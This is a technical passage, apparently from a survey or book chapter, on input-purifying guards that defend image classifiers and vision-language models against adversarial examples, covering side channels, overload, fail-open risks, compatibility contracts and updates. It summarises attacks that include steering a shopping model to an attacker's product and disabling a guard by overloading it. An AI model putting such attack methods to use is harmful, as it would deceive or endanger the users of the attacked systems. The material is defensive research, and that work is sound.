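A guard may also leak information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who learn more about the training data or other users' queries from a whole system than from the model alone.

The clearest example is a guard that remembers past queries from all users. Blacklight does this so that attackers can't avoid detection by opening new accounts, and it rejects a picture that closely resembles an earlier one. An attacker can therefore find out whether somebody else has sent a certain picture by sending it and seeing whether the guard rejects it. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that users had sent and 1,000 that they hadn't, and the method was right about every picture.

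The attacker needs a close copy of the picture, so this method can confirm a suspicion but not reveal an unknown picture. Confirmation could still matter if the picture is a leaked document or a medical scan. Chen and colleagues' guard closes this leak by keeping a separate memory for each account, but this lets attackers spread their queries over many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones, but did not test this.

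A transforming guard without a memory processes each input separately, so it can't leak other users' queries in this way. It could leak them if the operator stores purified pictures to avoid repeating the work, because an unusually fast reply would then show that somebody had sent the picture before.

Preprocessing can also reveal training data. Language models read text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and text beyond a maximum length is dropped. An attacker can add padding and see when an earlier sentence stops affecting the output, which shows how many tokens the padding takes up. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to recover the whole vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, with about 820 million queries. Finding out how the model splits a particular text into tokens took only about 30,000 queries per megabyte.

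Developers usually build the vocabulary from common strings in the training data, and GPT-2's contains several Reddit usernames. GPT-2's vocabulary was already public, but one built from medical records might reveal private information. A text guard with its own vocabulary could have the same problem.

Filters on a model's output can also leak data. Some services stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word, so a blocked answer reveals that the text is in that data. In a simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 secret encryption keys to such a filter's list and recovered about 90% of them, using around 340,000 queries on average. The model was not trained on the keys, so the whole leak came from the filter.

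### Running time and overload

Guards differ widely in speed. Quiring and colleagues' filters take about a tenth of the time VGG19 needs to label a picture, but diffusion guards are far slower. At the speeds measured on an H100 processor, a service that receives ten pictures a second would need 11 H100s for NADD, 42 for DiffPure and 470 for Lee and Kim's eight-run guard.

This also makes the service easier to overload. An attacker can send a picture with almost no effort, but DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds to process it. If one processor runs the guard and ten pictures arrive every second, about 585 are waiting after a minute, and the last will wait 40 minutes.

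A gated guard, which purifies only inputs that a detector flags, needs less time on ordinary traffic. But an attacker can send pictures that the detector will flag, so the operator still has to plan for the case where every input needs purifying. Limiting the number of pictures per account helps only if new accounts are hard to get.

### Failing open and failing closed

Operators have to set a time limit and decide what happens when the guard exceeds it or crashes. The guard fails open if the service sends the unprocessed input to the classifier, and fails closed if the service refuses the input. Operators can also switch to a faster, weaker guard, such as JPEG compression.

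If the guard fails open, an attacker can disable it by overloading it, then send an adversarial example made for the classifier alone. Robust accuracy measured with the guard running doesn't apply to this attack. If the guard fails closed, the same overload makes the service refuse honest users' inputs.

The choice can also depend on which part failed. If the decoder crashes, failing open means giving the original file to the classifier's decoder, which breaks the rule against re-reading it, so a service has good reason to refuse any file the guard can't decode. If the file decodes but the purifier times out, the service can pass on the decoded pixels, which keeps the protection against malformed files but loses the protection against adversarial changes.

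Suppose a website screens 100,000 uploaded pictures a day for banned content, and its guard fails for an hour, affecting about 4,200 of them. If the guard fails closed, the site holds these pictures back and publishes the acceptable ones later, so most users face only a delay. If it fails open, the classifier still catches most ordinary banned pictures, but an attacker who caused the failure can use that hour to publish adversarial ones. Failing closed is usually better here, as long as the site only delays the pictures. If it instead treated every unscreened picture as banned and suspended the uploaders' accounts, it would punish thousands of honest users. The decision is also harder for live video, which is no longer live if the site holds it back.

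A car that reads road signs with a camera can't wait in this way. At 50 km/h, it travels about 57 metres in the 4.13 seconds that DiffPure needs for one picture, so a guard this slow is useless here. With a fast guard and 30 frames a second, refusing a single frame does little harm, because the car moves less than half a metre before the next one arrives. If the guard refuses every frame for several seconds, the car can't read signs, and failing closed is safe only if the car has something to fall back on, such as stored map data, a lower speed or a driver who can take over.

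Failing open would usually work in the car because most road signs are genuine and the classifier usually reads those correctly without the guard. But an attacker may be able to design a sign that both makes the guard fail and fools the classifier. As a compromise, the car could use unguarded readings only for mild precautions. It could slow down gently for a possible stop sign but ignore an unguarded reading that raises the speed limit. It also shouldn't brake hard on an unguarded reading, since a false stop sign could then cause a rear-end collision.

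## Fitting a guard to a classifier it was not built with

A guard is compatible with a classifier if the classifier can still use clean inputs after they pass through the guard. The guard's output must resemble the classifier's training data and keep the information that determines the label. A guard can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Swapping red and blue in every photograph loses no information, but it produces blue stop signs, which the training data doesn't contain. Smoothing a photograph of a speed-limit sign may produce an ordinary-looking image with unreadable digits. An engineer can correct the first error by swapping the colours back, but no later step can recover the digits.

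Compatibility depends on both the guard and the classifier. The smoothing guard might work well in front of a classifier that only has to tell signs from trees.

### An example interface contract

An interface contract specifies in writing what the guard will output and what input the classifier requires. The example below is for a guard in front of ResNet-50, and its limits for distortion, randomness and latency are invented.

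| Item | Agreed value |
|---|---|
| Size | 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, after shrinking by a named method and a central crop |
| Value range | 0 to 1, with no undefined values |
| Colour order | Red, green, blue |
| Normalisation | The classifier shifts and scales the colours itself, so the guard must not |
| Allowed distortion | The label stays the same for at least 97% of 2,000 stored clean pictures |
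| Randomness | Fresh random values for every request; five runs per picture, and the majority label wins |
| Latency | 95% of pictures within 100 milliseconds; the service refuses a picture after 500 |

The contract specifies the shrinking method because model authors rarely describe how they resized their images, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes. In tests by *ML-EXray* (2021), a different resizing function changed an image classifier's accuracy by 1 to 3%. In *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the central crop changed accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5%. *SysNoise* (2023) found that OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg produce different pixels from the same JPEG file, and that accuracy drops when the decoder used in service differs from the one used in training.

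A mismatch in colour order can easily go unnoticed. OpenCV returns colours as blue, green, red by default, while PyTorch and TensorFlow models take red first. If the guard's developers read pictures with OpenCV and forget to reorder the colours, a red pixel on a stop sign, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), reaches the classifier as (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which is blue. The array still has the right size and every value lies between 0 and 1, so automatic checks pass and nothing crashes. Tests with black-and-white pictures pass too, because grey pixels have three equal values and reordering doesn't change them.

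The classifier still recognises many objects by their shape, so accuracy may fall only a little. For object detectors, *ML-EXray* reports that a wrong colour order or normalisation lowered mean average precision, a standard score, by up to 4%. A developer could easily mistake a drop of that size for the normal effect of adding a guard. Passing one plain red picture through the guard and checking the numbers that come out would reveal the fault.

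Someone who controls the classifier could also fix such a fault by changing the classifier. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) lists reversed colours among its deployment faults and shows that adjusting a network's early layers can cancel a fixed rescaling of each colour. This works because the rescaling removes no information from the picture.

The limit on distortion is the hardest item to write. An average pixel difference is easy to compute, but it can stay small over a whole photograph even when the guard makes a line of small print unreadable, so the example counts changed labels instead.

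### Guards in front of a model that reads text

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the visual evidence is small. They put diffusion guards in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that takes a picture and a written question. They tested it on TextVQA, a collection of questions about photographs that contain text, and on a simulated web shop. In the shop, the model saw a 960 by 540 pixel page with five products and had to pick the one it was asked for, so it was in effect a classifier with five labels.

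Lin and colleagues mainly used DC as the guard, the method from *Divide and Conquer* that varies the noise within a picture. Its diffusion model works on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so the original method resizes every input to that size. Resizing the shop page this way shrinks a product photo from 176 by 176 pixels to about 47 by 83. They compared this with a version that cuts the full-size picture into overlapping tiles, purifies each tile and blends the results. They also ran SSNI and DiffCAP on tiles. SSNI estimates a noise level for each input, and DiffCAP adds noise until a stopping rule applies.

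The table shows the clean cost, meaning the points of accuracy lost on unattacked inputs.

| Guard | TextVQA | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| DC, picture resized | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| DC, tiles, 200 denoising steps | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| DC, tiles, 4 denoising steps | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| SSNI, tiles | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | −0.8 | 1.0 |

Resizing accounts for most of the damage. On 1,000 further TextVQA questions, the resized version cost 41.5 points and the four-step tiled version 5.9.

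The gap between 200 steps and 4 steps on TextVQA is misleading, however. All these guards are random, so Lin and colleagues purified each picture several times and combined the results. They took a vote over 20 runs for the 4-step version but averaged the scores of four runs for the 200-step version. When they averaged four runs for both, the losses were 10.8 and 11.4 points. The contract should therefore state the rule for combining runs and the time it takes. One run of the 4-step version on a TextVQA picture takes 1.41 seconds, so 20 runs take about 28 seconds.

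The guard has to purify the parts of the picture that matter to the task, because attacks concentrate there, even though purifying them reduces accuracy. Purifying only the product photos reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, and purifying everything else barely reduced it. On TextVQA, an attack confined to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 25 of 50 pictures, while an equally large alteration elsewhere succeeded on 1 of 21.

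### Comparing guards at the same clean cost

To compare guards fairly, Lin and colleagues set each simple transformation to the strength at which its drop in performance on clean inputs was closest to DC's without exceeding it. In the web shop, the settings were JPEG at quality 60, rounding to 3 bits, and added noise of 8/255.

The attacker could change each pixel in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the products recognisable to people. The attacker knew the model but not the guard, and designed the change to survive ordinary web processing such as compression and rescaling. Without a guard, the attack steered the model to the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages. The best simple transformation barely helped, keeping the right choice on 40.0% of the pages, while four-step DC kept it on 85.0%. On 273 new pages, against a wider set of attacks, four-step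 DC kept the right choice on 83.2% and the simple transformations on at most 44.0%.

Lin and colleagues then attacked the guard and model together. The table gives accuracy in percent. The unaware attacks in it also come from the wider set, so DC's accuracy differs slightly from 85.0. "Fixed noise" is a diffusion guard that uses one noise level for the whole page.

| Guard | Clean cost | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
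|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC, 4 steps, more background noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Fixed noise | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise of 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| SSNI (20 pages) | 2.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP (20 pages) | 1.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

DC lost 30 points but stayed far ahead of JPEG and added noise. The version with more background noise seems worthwhile, since it lost 2.3 more points of clean accuracy but gained 23 points under the aware attack.

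These figures are upper limits for the diffusion guards, though, and the attack appears not to have been at full strength. When Lin and colleagues ran it for three times as many steps on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with fixed noise fell by another 15 points, although DC's fell by only 2.5. In a check on ten pages, DC's accuracy was 70% with a budget of 8/255 and 75% with 24/255. A larger budget should make an attack more effective, so the attack was probably missing changes that would have worked. Ten pages are too few to estimate how far it fell short.

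The mask that sets where DC adds more noise, and ties DC to one model, made little difference. Removing it lowered accuracy under the unaware attack by 3.3 points on the original pages and 1.6 on the new ones, and both differences could be due to chance. This helps anyone who wants a separate guard, because DC without the mask needs no access to the model. SSNI did worse than a fixed noise level, which uses no estimate. When both lowered accuracy on clean photos by the same amount, the fixed level kept 75.0% of choices right and SSNI kept 56.7%. SSNI's estimate hardly rose when the attacker altered a photo.

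The web shop results may overstate how well the diffusion guards work, because the shop's product photos and the diffusion model's training data both come from ImageNet. A real shop's photos would be less similar to the training data.

### Simple guards in front of compact networks

A guard may fit a classifier poorly even when the images are ordinary photographs. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* compared ResNet50 with two compact networks common on phones and cameras. The compact networks use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel of the image separately and then mix the channels. This takes far fewer calculations than filtering and mixing in one step.

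The experiment used 500 pictures that all three networks labelled correctly. The attacker ran FGSM on each network without knowing about the guard. The table shows the results for the weakest attack, as the percentage of fooled pictures for which the guard restored the right label. (The published figures match shares of the 471 pictures on which the attack fooled ResNet50 and the 454 on which it fooled MobileNetV2.)

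| Guard | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.2 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 29.1 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 22.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Halving the size and enlarging again | 15.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

With stronger attacks, no guard restored even 9% on MobileNetV2. The guards also greatly reduced EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean pictures. The median filter lowered it by 44.8 points, and rounding to 4 bits lowered it by 43.0.

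The paper suggests that processing channels separately aligns the network more closely with the attack, while ResNet50's shortcut connections carry coarse information past the damage. It did not test this explanation. Three networks are also too few to isolate the effect of one design feature, since they differ in size and other details.

The EfficientNetB0 column needs particular caution. The paper reports the same similarity score between the attacked pictures and the originals, 4.56 decibels, at every attack strength. That score corresponds to a typical pixel difference of 59% of the full range, which a tiny alteration can't produce. The paper attributes it to the network's built-in input scaling and leaves these scores out of its comparisons. But if the experiment also gave the network attacked pictures on the wrong scale, that would explain why the weakest attack fooled it every time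 and why no guard helped. The failure would then result from violating the value-range clause, not from the network's design. The MobileNetV2 result doesn't have this problem, because its similarity score at the weakest attack is the same as ResNet50's.

Across the guards' settings, the picture similarity score also did not correlate significantly with protection, measured as the share of labels restored on ResNet50 or MobileNetV2.

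The paper proposes using these filters as detectors instead, because they change the labels of many clean pictures but rarely repair attacked ones. Its formula flags an input when filtering changes the network's output a lot. If filtering changes the output more for clean pictures than for attacked ones, this rule would flag the clean pictures. A low repair rate also doesn't show that the output for attacked pictures stayed the same, since filtering may have changed one wrong label to another.

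### Retraining the classifier on the guard's outputs

If the classifier finds the guard's outputs unfamiliar, an obvious remedy is to show it some. Its owner runs the training pictures through the guard and trains further on the results:

minimise over θ the average of loss(f(g(x)), y; θ)

Training the classifier on the guard's output often restores much of the lost accuracy, as it did in Carlini and colleagues' certified system. It can't help where the guard has removed the information the classifier needs. For example, if the guard makes the printed labels in photographs illegible, the classifier can at best learn to guess the text.

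Retraining the classifier to fit the guard gives up the independence that made the guard attractive. The retrained classifier suits one guard and may do worse on raw pictures, which matters if the guard fails and lets them through. Training on a mixture of guarded and raw pictures should reduce that risk.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that most guards that rely on randomness lack enough of it to withstand even standard PGD. It also found a trade-off between robustness and invariance, meaning that the better a classifier copes with the random transformation, the less the transformation protects it.

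The guard that randomly shifts the cat picture one pixel left or right shows why. Against it, an attacker can use only the pixels whose two possible weights have the same sign. If these make up a share q of the 10,000 pixels, changing each by ε lowers the score by 10,000 × q × ε × 0.02. Bringing a score of +1 down to 0 then takes

ε = 0.005 / q

With unrelated weights, q is about one half and the attacker needs 0.01. Retraining rewards the classifier for giving the same score after both shifts, which makes the two weights more likely to agree. The attacker needs 0.0067 when they agree for three quarters of the pixels, and 0.005 when they agree for all of them, the same as with no guard.

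The same reasoning applies to any classifier in the extreme case where f(g_r(x)) is the same for every random choice r, including on attacked pictures. An attack that works for one choice then works for all of them. Retraining on clean pictures doesn't fully enforce this invariance, so some protection may remain. The argument also covers only the protection that comes from randomness. A purifier that restores an attacked picture to nearly the original can still help a classifier trained on its outputs. According to Gao's slides on the work, random guards also have some use against weaker attackers because they still make black-box attacks harder.

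Hill and colleagues object to retraining for a different reason. They argue that a transformation strong enough to remove an attack usually also ruins an ordinary classifier's accuracy, so its effect on the picture is itself a kind of adversarial signal, though a visible one. On this view, training the classifier to handle that signal is directly analogous to adversarial training. The analogy is loose, because adversarial training searches for the change that hurts the current classifier most, while a guard changes pictures in the same way regardless of the classifier's weaknesses. Retraining on a guard's outputs is closer to ordinary training on distorted pictures. But the objection still matters when interpreting results like PurSAMERE's, which also came from a classifier trained on the guard's outputs.

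Hill and colleagues trained their guard and classifier independently. The guard reached 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% for an early adversarially trained classifier and 62.5% for a later one. ME-Net did far worse, although its classifier was trained on transformed pictures, so retraining does not guarantee robustness. The comparison with adversarially trained classifiers may somewhat favour Hill and colleagues, because they tested their guard with BPDA and themselves argue that the guard's chaotic behaviour keeps that attack from finding informative gradients.

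### Training the guard and moving it to other classifiers

The owner of a guard can instead leave the classifier unchanged and train the guard to suit it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* that this can make a system less accurate under attack than it would be without a guard. They tested three earlier learned denoisers, APE-G, HGD and NRP, each in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier that adversarial training had already made robust. Under AutoAttack on the whole system, accuracy was 44.1% without a guard and between 16.4% and 18.5% with one.

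The denoisers were trained only on attacks computed against the classifier alone. An attack aimed at a denoiser could make it amplify the perturbation instead of removing it. In one comparison, the denoised pictures were about two and a half times as far from the clean originals as the attacked pictures were.

Zhou and colleagues' method, JATP, trains the guard as follows:

1. Alter each training picture, within the budget, so as to disturb the combined system's internal features as much as possible.
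2. Run the altered picture through the guard and the classifier.
3. Adjust the guard, and only the guard, to reduce the classifier's errors, the disturbance of its features and the pixel difference from the clean picture.

The pixel difference is included to help the guard work with other classifiers. Without it, a guard could learn to produce odd pictures that one particular classifier labels correctly. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, the main effect was that the guard transferred less well.

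They then moved the guards to three classifiers that had not been used to train them. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a PGD attack on the whole system, in percent. Standard, MMA and MART are the methods used to train the three classifiers. In the JATP′ variant, the original classifier was trained along with the guard, but only the guard was moved to the new classifiers.

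| Guard | Standard | MMA | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38 / 43.29 | 82.88 / 43.56 | 78.19 / 48.54 |
| APE-G | 82.54 / 27.35 | 82.53 / 29.02 | 78.28 / 34.34 |
| HGD | 82.64 / 7.86 | 82.17 / 9.09 | 77.74 / 10.97 |
| NRP | 82.43 / 13.71 | 82.52 / 16.56 | 77.95 / 21.32 |
| JATP | 83.65 / 41.65 | 83.14 / 41.73 | 79.25 / 46.75 |
| JATP′ | 82.45 / 43.89 | 82.29 / 42.82 | 77.89 / 48.29 |

JATP had a similar effect on every classifier, raising clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points and lowering accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 1.8. That is much better than the older denoisers, but it leaves little reason to install the guard. All the classifiers, including the one JATP trained with, were adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, so the experiment doesn't show how the guard would perform with an ordinary classifier, which needs the most help.

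A diffusion guard needs no training with any classifier, but how much it lowers accuracy can still depend on the classifier. Lin and colleagues repeated their tests on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the web shop, four-step DC still worked well. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and kept 78.3% of choices right under the unaware attack, compared with at most 28.3% for simple transformations. On TextVQA, the resized version lowered clean accuracy by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the tiled version. The tiled version's drop was therefore about 26.5 points, compared with 4.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B on the same photographs and questions.

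## Updating one component without the other

A separate guard should make maintenance easier, because its owners can patch it against a newly published attack without changing the classifier. This is convenient if the classifier is expensive to retrain, belongs to another company or has a regulator's approval. But patching only the guard assumes that a better guard makes a better system. That assumption is usually safe in ordinary software, where programmers can replace a well-designed module without disturbing the rest of the program, but it is much less safe for learned components.

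### Entanglement and self-defeating improvements

Two learned components are entangled if changing one changes how well the other works. Sculley and colleagues (2015) described this problem as "changing anything changes everything". *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to missing specifications. When a learned model's correct output isn't defined in writing, the next model comes to rely on whatever the first one happens to produce.

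Wu and colleagues call an update a self-defeating improvement if it makes a component better on its own test but makes a later component worse, even after engineers retrain the later one. To explain how this can happen, they split the later component's error into three parts. In the notation of a guarded system, let E(f, g) be the error rate of classifier f behind guard g, and let E₀ be the lowest error rate that any system could reach. Let f* be the best conceivable classifier for this guard's outputs, and f° the best one with f's architecture. Then E(f, g) − E₀ is the sum of:

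- upstream error, E(f*, g) − E₀, which comes from information the guard has removed
- approximation error, E(f°, g) − E(f*, g), which comes from the limits of the classifier's architecture
- estimation error, E(f, g) − E(f°, g), which comes from training that didn't find the best classifier of its type

Upstream error can rise when the guard's developers optimise for the wrong metric, such as average pixel difference. Approximation error can rise if the new outputs need a more complex classifier. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the second model can only separate classes with a straight line. An improved first model places points closer to their true positions, but a straight line no longer separates the two classes. Estimation error can rise if the second model would need more training examples to benefit from the improvement.

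Patching a guard is riskier than the case Wu and colleagues define, because the classifier isn't retrained. Its estimation error then also includes any mismatch with the new guard. Suppose that with the old guard the upstream error is 2 points and the other two errors are 1 point each, for a total of 4. A new guard keeps more detail, which cuts the upstream error to 1 point, but its images differ from those the classifier was trained on, so the estimation error rises to 4. The total is now 6 points. Retraining could reduce it to 3, but the patch was meant to avoid that.

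Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One network estimates disparity, or how far each object shifts between the left and right pictures. Nearby objects shift more, so the system can convert disparity into distance and give the detectors a three-dimensional map. The original disparity network was trained to minimise errors in distance, and the new one was trained to minimise errors in disparity itself. This lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues trained two types of detector with each network. The table shows the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better.

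| Detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained on nearby people | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained on nearby people | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Both car detectors got slightly worse. The new network is more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most cars are, so the upstream error probably rose.

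The loss for pedestrians has a different cause. The test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new network is better, but the detectors had also trained on distant people, whose shapes were noisier with the new network. When Wu and colleagues left distant people out of the training data, the new network helped both detectors, but Point-RCNN did only about as well as it had with the old network and all the training data.

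Applying this result to security guards is an inference. The study involved no attacks, and it used a disparity network, whose output is very different from its input, while a guard returns a similar picture. But the decomposition holds for any two components in a row, and some evidence from guards supports the inference. In Carlini and colleagues' certified system, for example, the accuracy of one fixed classifier depended heavily on which denoiser came before it. The decomposition describes average error on a fixed supply of inputs, however, and an attacker chooses new inputs after every patch, so only a new attack on the pair can measure the change in robust accuracy.

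### Negative flips

An update can also improve a system's overall accuracy while making it mislabel some inputs that the old version labelled correctly. These inputs are called negative flips. For example, the new version might label 9,600 of 10,000 inputs correctly, up from 9,500, but still have 150 negative flips.

| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 9,350 | 150 |
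| Old system wrong | 250 | 250 |

The reported 1-point gain does not show the 150 negative flips, which are more than a third of the new system's 400 errors. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, there would be about 380 negative flips, or 4% of the 9,500 inputs that the old system classified correctly.

The 150 new errors may matter more than the 250 that the update fixed. People who use the system have learned to work around its old errors but not its new ones. If the system looks for malware, an attacker can keep programs that the system has caught and try them again after each update.

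The closest published analogue to putting a new guard in front of an old classifier comes from document search. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a question-answering system's retriever, the component that finds passages for a language model to read. Every new retriever found a relevant passage for more questions than the old one did, but each also failed on some questions where the old one had succeeded. On one collection, the number of questions with a relevant passage among the top ten rose from 1,600 to 2,959, because the new retriever gained 1,422 questions and lost 63. On a smaller financial collection, another retriever gained 184 questions and lost 28, which was 9% of the old one's successes.

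The share of broken questions depended strongly on what counted as success. On a collection whose questions draw on several passages, it was about 2% when one relevant passage was enough and 12 to 17% when the retriever had to find every relevant passage. Adjusting one setting of the old retriever broke 20 to 23 of the 1,600 successes, while replacing it with one of the three new retrievers broke 63 to 97. Combining the old and new rankings cut one retriever's broken questions from 97 to 23, but the net gain fell from 1,177 questions to 873. A guarded system could similarly run both guards for a while and combine the classifier's scores, though this would require extra computation.

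### Training a new version to flip less

Most research on negative flips focuses on changing how the new classifier is trained. Positive-congruent training (PCT), a common method, adds a penalty when the new model's scores differ from the old model's, with a larger penalty on examples the old model got right.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, study updates that add new classes, such as teaching a sign recogniser new signs. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the new classes' scores, so the old classes have to outscore them by a wider margin. They remove the bonus afterwards. To protect accuracy on the new classes, the model also learns from both the old model and a new one trained in the ordinary way. The negative flip rate fell from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and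 from 9.15% to 6.09% on ImageNet. The overall error rate barely changed on either dataset.

Even when a new classifier is more robust overall, attacks can succeed on some images where they failed against the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) calls these images robustness negative flips. Its experiments used seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran a fresh attack on each, with a maximum change of 8/255. Replacing a classifier with a more robust one still produced flips on about 2 to 6% of images.

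Training to avoid ordinary flips can make this much worse. The table shows one of the paper's updates, in percent. PCAT adds adversarial examples to PCT's training. RCAT, the paper's own method, preserves the old model's behaviour only where attacks on it failed.

| Version | Clean error | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 15.48 | – | 44.05 | – |
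| New classifier, no further training | 12.89 | 3.27 | 40.65 | 5.25 |
| PCT | 5.35 | 1.12 | 84.05 | 40.35 |
| PCAT | 8.81 | 1.65 | 47.00 | 8.35 |
| RCAT | 11.81 | 2.27 | 40.45 | 4.85 |

A team that looked only at the clean columns would choose PCT and lose most of its protection. RCAT avoids that loss, but it hardly reduces robustness flips. Over ten updates, it lowered their rate by an average of 0.18 percentage points compared with swapping the classifier, or about four of the 2,000 test images.

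These methods retrain the classifier, so they don't directly help someone who wants to change only the guard. A team could add the same kind of penalty when training the new guard, with f(g(x)) from the old guard as the target, but this requires access to the classifier's internals. A team that can see only the classifier's output labels can still train several candidate guards and count how many predictions each one flips.

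A detector that can only refuse inputs is easier to control, since every negative flip it causes is a good input that it refused. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies this approach to a model that answers questions about images. The model stays fixed, and the system can only replace its answers with abstentions. The abstention threshold is set on held-out images to limit how many correct answers the system loses.

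### Which test results survive an update

Updating the preprocessing module but not the classifier invalidates every accuracy figure measured for the pair, with or without an attack. A patch that stops the latest attack may make the system vulnerable to an older one again, and testing on stored adversarial examples can't rule this out. The classifier's measured accuracy on raw inputs is still valid, which matters if the service fails open, sending raw inputs to the classifier when the module fails.

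**A new classifier with the old guard.** Test results for the guard's decoder, output format and speed remain valid. As before, the accuracy figures no longer apply, even if the new classifier has better published results, because nobody measured those results with this guard in place. A gated guard such as Kayhan and Yan's needs a new threshold. Whatever attackers have learned about the guard still applies.

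An outside provider may change its classifier without telling the operator. This invalidates the same results as any new classifier would, but the operator doesn't know it. To detect such changes, the operator can run a fixed set of pictures through the guard once, store the outputs, and send them to the provider every day to compare the labels. Reusing stored outputs prevents a random guard from causing differences in the labels. In the example with 150 negative flips, at least 4% of the labels changed (400 of 10,000), so a set of 100 typical pictures would show at least one change with a probability of at least 98% (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). But an update could weaken the system against attacks without changing any of these labels, so a contract that requires advance notice, or lets the operator stay on a named version, is safer.

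| Earlier result | New guard | New classifier | Silent change of classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's decoder, format and speed | Lapses | Holds | Holds |
| Classifier's accuracy without a guard | Holds | Lapses | Lapses unnoticed |
| Clean accuracy of the pair | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses unnoticed |
| Robust accuracy of the pair | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses unnoticed |
| Certified accuracy of the pair | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses unnoticed |

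### Releasing and rolling back the pair

Most results apply to a particular pair of preprocessing module and classifier, so each pair should have its own version number. That version should also cover the decoder, the thresholds and the rule for combining random runs, because changing any of them can change labels. The interface contract defines what each team may change, but an update can satisfy every clause and still change labels.

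A compatibility table records which pairs the team has tested. In this example, the team trained classifier 4 on the outputs of guard 8.

| | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 7 | Passed all tests, now live | Not tested |
| Guard 8 | Passed clean tests only | Passed all tests, ready for release |

Before release, the team reruns the clean tests and an adaptive attack on the new pair and counts both kinds of flip. Setting a separate flip limit for the most important labels helps. If none of 300 test pictures of weapons flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so rare but important classes need more test pictures than their share of traffic would give them.

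An adaptive test of a diffusion guard can take days, which is a problem when an attack is already in use. The team might release the patch after a shorter test and finish the full one afterwards, as long as the team doesn't claim in the meantime that the old robust accuracy still holds.

The new pair can then run on shadow traffic, meaning copies of live inputs, while users still get the old pair's labels. Nobody knows the true labels of live inputs, but people need to check only the pictures that the two pairs label differently. In the earlier example, that is a little over 400 in 10,000. With a random guard, the old pair also labels some pictures differently from run to run, so the team has to first measure how often that happens. The team can learn little about robustness from shadow traffic, because it may contain no attacks.

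In a staged release, the new pair serves a small share of users before it serves everyone. The service should assign each account to one pair. If it instead sent a random 1% of requests to the new pair, an attacker with a picture that fools only that pair could keep uploading it and would have about a 50% chance of success within 69 uploads.

If something goes wrong, the operator should restore the old guard and the old classifier together. Restoring guard 7 alone would put it in front of classifier 4, a pair nobody has tested. A rollback also brings back the weakness the patch was meant to fix, so the operator may want to add temporary measures, such as human review of some labels.

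After release, the operator can monitor the guard's outputs, for example how much it changes a typical picture and how often its detector flags one. A sudden rise could come from a faulty update, a new type of camera or an attack. A few adversarial pictures among 100,000 would not noticeably change these averages. To prevent some problems, Wu and colleagues suggest forcing each component's outputs into a fixed statistical form, so that an update changes the inputs to later components less, but they did not test this.

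### Does a new guard change an approved medical device?

Medical devices are especially hard to update because the classifier may have taken years to get a regulator's approval. Suppose researchers publish an attack on software that looks for small tumours in chest scans, and the manufacturer wants to defend against it by adding a denoising module without changing the classifier.

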